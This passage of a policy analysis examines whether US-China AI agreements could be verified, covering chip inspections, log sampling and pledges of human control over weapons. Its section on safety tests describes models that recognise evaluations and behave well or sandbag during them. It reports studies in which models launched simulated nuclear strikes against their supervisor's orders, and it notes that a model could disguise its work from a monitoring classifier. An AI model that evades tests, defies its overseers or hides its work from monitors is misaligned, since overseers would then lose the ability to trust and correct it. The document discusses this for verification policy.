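Critics and defenders also disagree about what would have happened without engagement. Johnston says the critics assume that the United States would have gained a two-decade head start in containing China. He thinks it could equally have faced a poorer but more hostile China that armed faster, helped North Korea and Iran with their nuclear plans and put more pressure on Taiwan. Neither possibility can be tested, but Clinton's speech narrows the alternatives a little. He pointed out that Congress was not voting on whether China would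 join the WTO. If Congress had voted no, European and Asian companies would still have traded with China under the new terms, and China would have grown richer anyway.

The Princeton scholar Aaron Friedberg blames Washington for underestimating how resilient, resourceful and ruthless the Chinese Communist Party was, according to The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, which partly disagrees with him. Wang Jisi, a scholar at Peking University, was less surprised by the outcome, observing in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?* that Americans have often thought they could change another country to their liking and then felt frustrated.

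### A trade promise that anyone could check

Donald Trump's first administration asked China to make specific purchases instead of waiting for it to change. In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. That brought the total commitment to $502.4 billion.

This promise was about as easy to check as a promise between rivals can be. The United States publishes its export figures every month, so it could check them without inspectors or Chinese help. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared the figures with the targets throughout. In October 2020, Fortune (2020) reported his estimate that China had met only about a third of that year's goal.

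His final count put China's purchases at $288.8 billion, or 57% of the commitment, according to The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022). Without the extra $200 billion, the target would have been about $302 billion, roughly what China would have bought in two years at 2017 levels. China therefore bought none of the extra $200 billion and fell about $14 billion short of even that lower amount. Farm purchases came closer to their target, reaching 83%, according to Mullen's *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*.

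The figures do not show whether China could have kept the promise. The pandemic hit both economies within weeks of the signing, and Bown had thought the $200 billion target "a bit too aspirational" from the beginning. Purchases also depend on what thousands of companies want to buy, which the Chinese government does not fully control. Verification established that China had missed the target, but the two governments could still argue about why.

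The American response was slow. In February 2022, after the purchase commitments had expired, a deputy US trade representative said it was "really clear" that China had not met them, and that the Biden administration was working with Chinese officials on the matter, according to Drovers' *U.S. December Exports to China Drop, Cementing 'Phase 1' Purchases Shortfall*. The United States did not open a formal investigation until October 2025, almost four years after the deadline and five after the shortfall had become obvious. The trade office's notice, USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), cites China's "apparent failure to comply".

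Jianli Yang, a Chinese dissident in the United States, wrote *On China Trade Issues, Trust Needs Verification* (2025) after Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce in their trade war. He argues that American trade concessions are easy to see and measure, whereas Chinese pledges are vague and hard to monitor. He has a point about many Chinese pledges, including the parts of Phase One on intellectual property. But he also cites Phase One as evidence, and its largest promise was a precise number that Washington could check from its own records. China still missed that number, and as with the radar at Krasnoyarsk, the difficulty was deciding what to do after detecting the breach.

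Scott Bessent, who now speaks for the United States in the talks on AI, knows this history. At his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025, he said he would press China to keep its Phase One commitments.

### Change through trade with Russia

Germany expected that trade with Moscow would gradually open up Russian politics and make war too expensive. Germans called this policy *Wandel durch Handel*, "change through trade". The phrase echoes "change through rapprochement", the slogan the Social Democrat Egon Bahr used in 1963 to argue for more contact with communist East Germany. West Germany began buying Soviet gas in the 1970s and kept buying it through the crises of the later Cold War. The policy's supporters took this to show that trade could survive political conflict.

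Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 should have prompted a serious reassessment of engagement. Germany joined European sanctions, but the next year German companies and Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of pipelines under the Baltic Sea. The German government supported the project. By 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports.

German Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted approval of Nord Stream 2 on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had been one of the policy's main advocates as foreign minister, said that April that holding on to the pipeline had clearly been a mistake. Russia cut its gas deliveries over the summer and had stopped sending gas through the older Nord Stream pipeline by early September.

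Both expectations failed. Russia became more repressive during the years of growing trade, and the prospect of losing Germany, its best gas customer, did not deter it from war. The two countries depended on each other, but dependence restrains a government only if it minds losing the trade more than it values what it hopes to gain, and Vladimir Putin evidently did not. Germany had to replace much of its energy supply within months.

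Defenders of the policy could reply, much as Johnston does about China, that Russia might have been more aggressive and acted sooner without German trade. The early trade with the Soviet Union may also have done some good, and Germany's real mistake may have been to continue the policy unchanged after 2014. Even on that view, the government made itself more dependent after a clear warning.

### Do the AI talks assume convergence?

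American officials no longer claim that contact will change China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in a November 2026 speech in New York that the two countries' interests would not always coincide and that their approaches would "not always converge". He described the AI dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between "our two systems". He was proposing to deal with China as it is, whereas Clinton had asked Congress to bet that it would change.

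A deal between rivals can work on those terms, as the INF Treaty did. The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated during the Cold War to prevent accidental nuclear explosions. But the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects does assume a much more modest kind of convergence, in which officials and engineers on both sides worry about similar dangers and test for them in similar ways.

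There is some evidence for this in the two countries' own documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 of them, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They included laws, regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers describing new models. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each mentioned. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved differences between their grades by discussion. The team did not formally measure how often the labellers agreed.

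| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; simulated attacks |
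| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The choice of documents makes the overlap more credible than overlap in summit statements would be. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people and companies. A Chinese standard for the reliability of AI products is mainly meant for Chinese manufacturers, so its drafters had little reason to use it to reassure Washington.

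The American half of the comparison is now dated, however, because it relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, whose views may differ from the government's. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the revocation but expect some continuity in American policy.

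Similar words can also hide different concerns. Both countries' documents mention the danger of AI helping someone make chemical weapons. The American order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a weapon-maker could already find elsewhere. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss a banned chemical might pass the Chinese test, but an American evaluator would still want to know what it could do if someone got around the refusal. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 did mention chemical and biological weapons directly, but a later draft dropped the reference.

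Agreement on paper also does not show that either government enforces its own rules, or would accept limits if the other did. Both can want reliable AI products for their own markets while racing to build the most capable models. The strong overlap is mostly on topics like product reliability, where neither country has to trust the other. Disclosure of information and controls on inputs, which an agreement with inspections would probably need, are among the topics with the weakest overlap.

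## Which AI commitments could be checked?

Evidence about a commitment helps only if breaking it leaves different traces from keeping it. At Votkinsk, the difference was 20 centimetres in the length of a missile stage. For AI, the difference depends heavily on the commitment. Training a frontier model requires a great many chips, but a weapon that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single software setting.

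The table compares six commitments that the two governments have made, discussed or could make. Hidden capacity means AI chips or data centres that a state has not declared.

| Commitment | Observable trace | Ease of faking | Present state of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on compute or large training runs | Chips, buildings, power use, computer records | Hard at a known site, easier with hidden capacity | Promising, but checks on how chips are used need more research |
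| Safety tests before release | Test reports, and the model itself if outsiders may test it | Fairly easy, since a dangerous model can pass | Many tests, none that both countries accept |
| Limit on research into new methods | Code, records, staff, small experiments | Hard inside a monitored company, easy in secret | Some methods ready, others only proposals |
| Protection of models from theft | Security rules, audits, access records | Fairly easy, since a copied file stays where it was | No agreed method between the two states |
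| Reporting of incidents | The reports, and any harm that outsiders notice | Easy if the incident stays inside a laboratory | A channel, with no announced means of checking |
| Human control of weapons | Doctrine, exercises, logs | Very easy | No agreed definitions and no method |

### Training runs, theft and incidents

A limit on large training runs looks the easiest to check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes such a run as fairly visible because it takes chips, power and coordination, and can produce evidence before the model is finished. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared checks on AI chips with the history of nuclear inspections and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those the nuclear powers managed. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would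 need secure and affordable ways to check the chips in a data centre without exposing the owner's secrets, and governments would need to start with an incomplete system that they could expand quickly.

Even a well-checked limit on training could stop serving its purpose. Daley points out that developers can give a finished model more computing power while it works on a problem, which can add new abilities without a new training run. A state could then obey the limit and still get the kind of system the limit was meant to prevent.

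Protection against theft is harder to check. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so even the owner may not notice. To prove that its companies guard their models well, a government would have to show the safeguards to its rival, which is one of the most likely thieves. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so a government could sincerely promise to protect models and still fail.

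A government can read the incident reports it receives but can't tell how many it should have received. If an AI system attacks a foreign company, the victim may speak up and reveal that a report is missing. If an accident happens inside a laboratory, only a few employees may know about it. The incident channel agreed in September has this weakness too.

### What did Biden and Xi promise in Lima?

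The nuclear pledge is one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), which says the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a speaker calls the matching statements a win for American diplomacy but declines to call them an agreement.

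Two months earlier, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit on military AI in Seoul had adopted a wider, non-binding pledge on nuclear weapons, but China had not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The pledge calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. American policy has used much the same words since 2022. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which may be why China could accept it.

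The narrower wording leaves out most of the likely uses of AI. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) names three: warning of an attack, targeting, and advice to decision makers. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If software had replaced Petrov and passed the alarm on, and Soviet leaders had then ordered a nuclear attack, they would have satisfied the Lima wording because people still made the decision.

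The phrase "human in the loop" used to cover jobs like Petrov's. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says it has historically included people who check the information from nuclear command systems, as well as those who decide on a launch. The association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they see.

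Su and colleagues report that China uses the term "nuclear command and control" mainly for software and applications, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Each government could therefore keep the promise as it understands it and still appear to the other to be breaking it. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle.

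### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is vaguer than the Lima statement, and it is known only from what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times quotes three descriptions from the same interview, and each amounts to a different promise:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This would cover even a drone's choice of which truck to hit.
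- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The drone could now choose its own truck, unless the strike counted as major.
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Once an officer had started the operation, software could choose every target in it.

Nobody has defined "major". An invasion would surely qualify, but it is less clear whether a cyberattack on a power grid or a warship's automatic defence against incoming missiles would. A person may be too slow to approve each shot in a warship's defence, so both navies would have a reason to want it exempt. Trump told NBC that he and Xi also favoured at least minimal limits on AI in general. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

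In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi speaks only of human control over AI in general. The account's paragraph on what both sides agreed includes an action plan for the relationship but does not mention AI. Xi had already used almost the same phrase about human control at the White House in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development'*, so his November remark may not be a new promise.

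VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included Bessent's version. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. In November 2025 a Chinese government paper on arms control had already called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", so Xi could have agreed without changing Chinese policy. But that also means Washington would learn little from his agreement. And unless China publishes its own version, the United States will find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking the understanding.

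### Why does human control look the same from outside?

Suppose a military drone has two modes. In one, an operator must approve each target before the drone fires, and in the other, it fires on its own. The aircraft, sensors and AI model are the same in both. An inspector who watched an operator approve targets would learn only how the unit behaves during a visit. Someone could switch modes the next morning, and satellite images would not show the change.

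Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* argues that software leaves nothing to weigh or count. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, similarly finds no simple way to verify promises of human control over nuclear weapons, even if every nuclear state made them. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but they would also need to know that the weapon runs the same code in wartime. A rival who had read the code might also learn how to defeat the weapon.

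Even a real approval button may not give a person much control. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني* ("A US-Chinese understanding") explains that approval can become a formality if the officer lacks the time or the independent information to review a recommendation. For example, if a system proposed 120 targets an hour, one officer would have 30 seconds to review each. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. An officer who accepted all 120 might formally meet that definition even though the targets were in effect chosen by software.

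Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. The United States also wants AI to speed up its commanders' decisions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon programme that uses AI to organise and analyse information from across the armed forces. One of the programme's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command and control.

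### What partial evidence could exist?

Governments could offer better evidence of human control than a sentence in a readout, starting by publishing their military doctrine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes the American directive on autonomous weapons, which requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" can be read many ways, and the directive doesn't show what any weapon actually does. But a government that secretly wanted the opposite would have to issue other orders and train people to follow them, and any of those people might disclose them. Congress has also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

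Foreign observers at military exercises could measure how quickly a unit responds. If it answered a simulated attack within a second, they could be fairly sure that no officer had weighed that particular response. A slow response would be much weaker evidence that an officer had weighed it, because the unit could act more slowly in an exercise than it would in combat.

Weapons and command systems could also keep logs of who approved each strike, when, and how long that person looked at the information. After an accident, a government could show the log to support its account. But the owner controls the recorder and could alter the log or keep a second one. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem by keeping radiation detectors in a store that neither could open alone. It is hard to imagine a military today letting its rival seal a recorder into a working command system.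 A log of a decision to use nuclear weapons would also come too late to help.

### What does a passed safety test prove?

A promise to test AI models before release is easier to check than a promise of human control, because outsiders can run the tests themselves if a government gives them access to the model. However, some models can recognise a test, which may look more artificial than a real request, and behave differently in it. They may refuse to do something they would do for an ordinary user, or perform worse at a dangerous task than they could.

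Scher warns that researchers have no evaluation methods that hold up against "increasingly test-aware AI models", citing 2026 reports from Anthropic and Meta. He concludes that test results can't be definitive evidence and can only show where inspectors should investigate further.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if some dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose that 50 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and passes all the safe ones. Then 5 dangerous models and 50 safe ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. If 30 of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, and the test catches 90% of the other 20, then 32 dangerous models pass along with the 50 safe ones, and the chance rises to about 39%. A government that wanted to cheat could raise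 it further by training its model to do well on the tests.

A failed safety test is usually more informative than a passed one, because a model that completes a dangerous task is evidently capable of it. Failures are harder to interpret when a test is meant to show what a model would choose to do. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These results are worrying, but a model that thought it was playing a game might have been more reckless than it would be in a real crisis.

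The two governments would also have to agree on which tests to use. In the chemical weapons example from their documents, a model that refuses to help might satisfy Chinese testers but not American ones. To find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse, testers may have to retrain it or remove its safeguards. One country would then have to give the other's testers a version of its best model without safeguards.

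Even then, the testers could not promise that they had found everything. Scher notes that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do. A developer can always argue that a test exaggerates the danger, and a rival that a harder test would have found more.

Tests could still play a smaller part in verification. If an agreement restricted both compute and research, models should no longer improve quickly, so a sudden jump in test scores would suggest cheating. Scher lists this as a possible check but notes two limits. Inspectors need access to the model, so they can't use the check to find a wholly secret project. Researchers also have trouble predicting how much a model should improve from a given amount of training, which makes it hard to tell when an improvement is suspicious.

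### Could anyone check a limit on AI research?

Scher's June 2026 paper is mainly about a more ambitious commitment, set out in a draft agreement he co-wrote, to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. A cap on compute would not be enough, because better methods and data would let developers get more out of the same chips, so the agreement would also ban some research. Scher leaves open which research to ban, although the choice would affect how easily anyone could check compliance with the ban.

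He catalogues 28 mechanisms and sorts them into four groups. Five of the 28 would raise confidence without being verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Research needs few chips and leaves little to see |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Code reviews, resident auditors, records | Inspectors must know that they see all the work |
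| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training, monitoring of what models do | They do not reach hidden capacity |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Tighter security, limits on models that can do research | Ideas leak easily, and states can break into companies |

Several of the mechanisms have precedents outside AI. American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and full-time auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, though no member has ever done so.

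For known companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment records and tell inspectors only about possible breaches, which would protect the company's other secrets. The checks would work only if inspectors could be sure that the system saw all the relevant code and that nobody had fooled it. Inspectors would also have to trust the reviewing AI, which raises the problem of testing again.

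Another of his favoured checks could catch some secret research. A cheat might discover a new training method on a small hidden cluster but need a much larger one to build a powerful model with it. If inspectors monitored all the largest clusters and reviewed the training there for undeclared methods, the cheat would have to give up using those clusters or risk discovery.

Scher finds checking weakest at secret data centres. He cites a study that estimated developers could have produced about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with very little compute. He knows of no method that could reliably find every computing cluster in the world small enough to do such work. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips to reach the frontier and become easier to notice.

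For now, such a project would also need people with rare skills. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research, few enough that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the best hope of exposing a secret programme. The Soviet biological weapons programme partly supports this view. Defectors revealed its full scale, but the first left about 17 years after it began. China might also produce fewer whistleblowers than the United States, where employees can more safely go to the press.

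Scher warns that a government could use some of these tools to spy on its citizens or suppress legitimate research. This risk is much greater with software that monitors researchers at work than with whistleblower schemes, where it is small.

Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be, and he expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring those systems closely would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But a secret project could copy AI systems instead of hiring researchers, which would leave inspectors with fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Once AI systems can do the research by themselves, the project would need only compute, so inspectors would have to find its chips.

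## How could one state inspect another's AI data centres?

Even a secret project with very few staff would need chips, and chips are easier to inspect than ideas or software. Inspectors can count them, a handful of companies make nearly all the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months. The United States and China have no agreement to inspect each other's data centres, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspections would work. Some of the necessary tools exist today, and others exist only as designs.

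### Why count chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, explains why AI chips are a better target for inspectors than electricity or algorithms. Thousands of AI chips fill a large room or a building, and they are used for little besides AI and scientific computing. Electricity has far more uses outside AI, and a stored algorithm takes up almost no space.

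Inspectors could also monitor the chip supply chain, which depends on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to fast memory, which only three companies make. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as American inspectors once monitored the single gate of the missile factory at Votkinsk. Baker and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which inspectors check the locations of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction.

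China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, so monitors would have to be posted at Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that nobody can track, but this would work only if the government in charge of the factory agreed.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a state could break a limit without building any single data centre large enough to look suspicious.

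### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a state has agreed to cap the compute used to train any one model. It has a data centre with 100,000 chips, which it has reported under the agreement and opened to checks. Such a data centre is called a declared facility. The steps below combine several proposals.

The host state first declares the site and its chips, and from then on it also reports what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues consider the list of sites the less sensitive part, and compare it to the lists of bases that Washington and Moscow exchanged.

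Inspectors could visit a data centre to count its chips, check for rooms that are not on the plans, and install cameras that show signs of any tampering. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if the host allowed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such methods, likewise classes physical inspection as "currently deployable". But inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The review also cites researchers who think a much more demanding package, with destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

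Inspectors can count the chips to confirm that they are in the building, but they need instruments to learn what the chips are doing. Power meters can show which chips are running and for how long. They are a poor guide to how much useful work the chips do, because a chip may use anything from under 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and the software. Network taps, which copy data as it passes along a cable, provide more detail.

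The host state keeps a log of its workloads, with the code, the data and regular snapshots of each model in training. It gives the inspectors only a hash of each entry, a short string of characters computed from the entry by a standard formula. Nobody can work out an entry from its hash, but changing a single character of the entry produces a different hash, so the host can't secretly rewrite the log later.

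Once they have the hashes, the inspectors choose random segments of the log. In a training run, a segment is the work between two snapshots of the model. The host loads the earlier snapshot, the code and the data onto a separate computer that both sides trust. This computer checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation. If the result is close enough to the later snapshot, the segment passes. For a finished model, the computer runs some of the logged requests again and compares the answers.

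Finally, the inspectors calculate whether the workloads they checked account for all the chips' time. In 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Suppose the checked workloads account for 68 million of them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the missing 4 million chip-hours could have supplied about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The missing hours could hide a run that breaks the strictest of these limits, but not one that breaks either of the others.

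An honest host could also have unexplained compute, for instance because its engineers used the chips inefficiently. Inspectors would raise a false alarm if they assumed that every chip always ran at its best, but they could miss cheating if they allowed for a lot of waste. Baker and colleagues conclude that these outside measurements suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of unexplained compute. They suggest that the inspecting state could reduce that share by helping the host run its chips more efficiently, although this would also help a rival.

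### What can a random sample catch?

If 1% of the segments in a log are false, each segment that inspectors pick has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 300 segments in a sample are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors who check 300 segments therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one.

The length of the log hardly affects this result. For a log of a million segments, the trusted computer would have to repeat only 0.03% of the work. Smaller amounts of cheating take more checks to find. Inspectors need about 30 checks for a 95% chance of catching a log that is 10% false, and about 3,000 for one that is 0.1% false. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that 3,200 checks would find misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence.

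At the example site, 1% of a month's work is about 10²⁴ operations, which is the strictest proposed limit. With 300 checks a month, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching a falsely logged run as soon as it reached that limit. Spreading the run over ten months would delay detection but hardly make it less likely. Only 0.1% of each month's log would be false, but the inspectors would make 3,000 checks in that time and again have about a 95% chance of finding something.

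The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise a false segment when they re-run it. This is difficult because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so an honest result may not match exactly, and the more difference inspectors tolerate, the more cheating they can miss. Developers can remove much of this variation. Cankaya and colleagues note that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes the results of a large commercial model repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. DeepSeek presumably did this for its own reasons, but repeatable results would also help inspectors.

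A host might also log a training run that never happened, to account for chip-hours it had used for something else. Researchers have proposed several defences. For example, the two sides could shuffle the training data in an order the host can't choose, and inspectors could test whether each snapshot of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on, as a real one should. Baker and colleagues warn that these defences have had limited testing and that someone may find new ways around them. Fixing the order in advance also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as is common in reinforcement learning.

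Sampling is unlikely to catch a cheat who needs to falsify only one or two segments. A host could, for example, join the records of two runs and present them as one, which leaves a false step only at the join. If that is one segment in 10,000, checking 300 segments gives a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running some tests that take little compute on every segment, as well as repeating a few segments in full.

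This arithmetic assumes that the log is complete. If the host leaves out a training run, the log contains no segments of it to sample, and inspectors could check any number of genuine entries without learning about it. To show that nothing is missing, they need the power meters, the network taps and the chip-hour count, and they need to know that the host has no other chips.

### How can inspectors check a model without seeing it?

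A frontier model is a file of numbers called weights, and no government would let a rival's inspectors take a copy. Missile inspectors at Votkinsk faced a similar problem.

Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster of computers that both states can trust. The inspecting state provides and operates the computers, so it knows that nobody has rigged the results. The host controls the room around them to prevent leaks. It blocks wireless signals, searches people as they leave and limits how much data can come out. Each pass-or-fail result is a single bit, so inspectors would leave with 300 bits after 300 checks, while a one-terabyte model contains about 8 trillion bits.

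Inspection works best when both sides agree on the tests in advance. Human inspectors who design tests as they go need to see more of the results, so they could learn more of the host's secrets. AI systems could do this job instead, because the two sides could wipe the systems' memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues are unsure when such systems will be capable and reliable enough.

Some chips offer another solution, called confidential computing. Both sides encrypt their data and approve one program that may use it. The chip runs only that program and signs the result. Inspectors can then run their test questions on the host's model without either side reading the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. The pilot shows that the method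 can work between partners, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would withstand a rival's intelligence service, since Intel alone reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology.

The network taps need similar care, because a tap that could read everything could be used for spying. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and sends the inspectors only hashes. An optical splitter, a piece of glass fibre that divides a beam of light, gives the host an identical copy of whatever goes to the inspectors, so the host can check that nothing else is leaving. Other splitters let the inspectors confirm that the hashes are correct. The device does not need a processor that both sides trust, which is useful because a 2026 survey that the team cites found no single reliable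 way to prove that a chip has no hidden functions.

The tap is meant to stop the host from getting the results of a secret training run out of the building without leaving a record. It would not stop the run itself, and it works only if there is no other route out. Guards, cameras and building inspections would have to ensure that, and the team leaves that work to others.

### Checks inside the chip and outside it

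Inspections could rely more on the chips themselves. In one version, each chip keeps a signed certificate of what it ran, with which code and data. This would give inspectors a very precise record, so they would no longer have to guess from power use or traffic. In a stricter version, the chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence, which would make them of little use in an undeclared building.

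One side or the other would distrust almost any chip. China would have to trust that an American company had hidden nothing in its design, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way. Chip designers also usually put speed ahead of security, and no update could repair a hardware flaw found after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

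Licences are also dangerous because whoever issues them can switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the host issue the licences while the inspectors watch.

Equipment outside the chips avoids some of these problems. Engineers can attach it to existing chips and design it purely for security, and both sides can take random samples apart to look for hidden parts. However, close monitoring might need one device per chip, or millions in all. Taps on data connections would also produce far too much data to keep. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples. Taps would reveal the most between individual chips, but those connections are so fast and so closely built in that manufacturers would have to redesign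 them.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure that needs no access to the host's code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out. A finished model could still answer questions, because text contains little data. But a large training run would be very slow, because the groups would have to exchange huge updates constantly. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody had added cables, which they could probably do with small changes to existing equipment.

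This measure separates training from use, but that is not always enough. If an agreement also restricts research, inspectors need to know whether a permitted model is helping with forbidden research. Scher suggests using software to classify what the model is doing, but warns that users or the model itself could disguise the work, much as people already trick the filters on public chatbots.

### Which tools exist now?

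Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers, based on a review of research and interviews with 18 experts. Each layer groups similar methods and could, if it worked perfectly, verify an agreement by itself. There are six so that a state would have to get past all of them to cheat.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Record what each chip runs | Distrust of the maker, flaws that nobody can repair | Limited versions exist, secure ones need research |
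| Network taps | Compare data traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Check that the declared work explains the chips' activity | Imprecise, with some unsolved technical problems | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give employees a safe way to report cheating | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Could start with little preparation |
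| Interviews | Reveal lies and contradictions | Some people lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| Intelligence services | Look for cheating without the host's help | Other countries can't easily check the findings | In use already |

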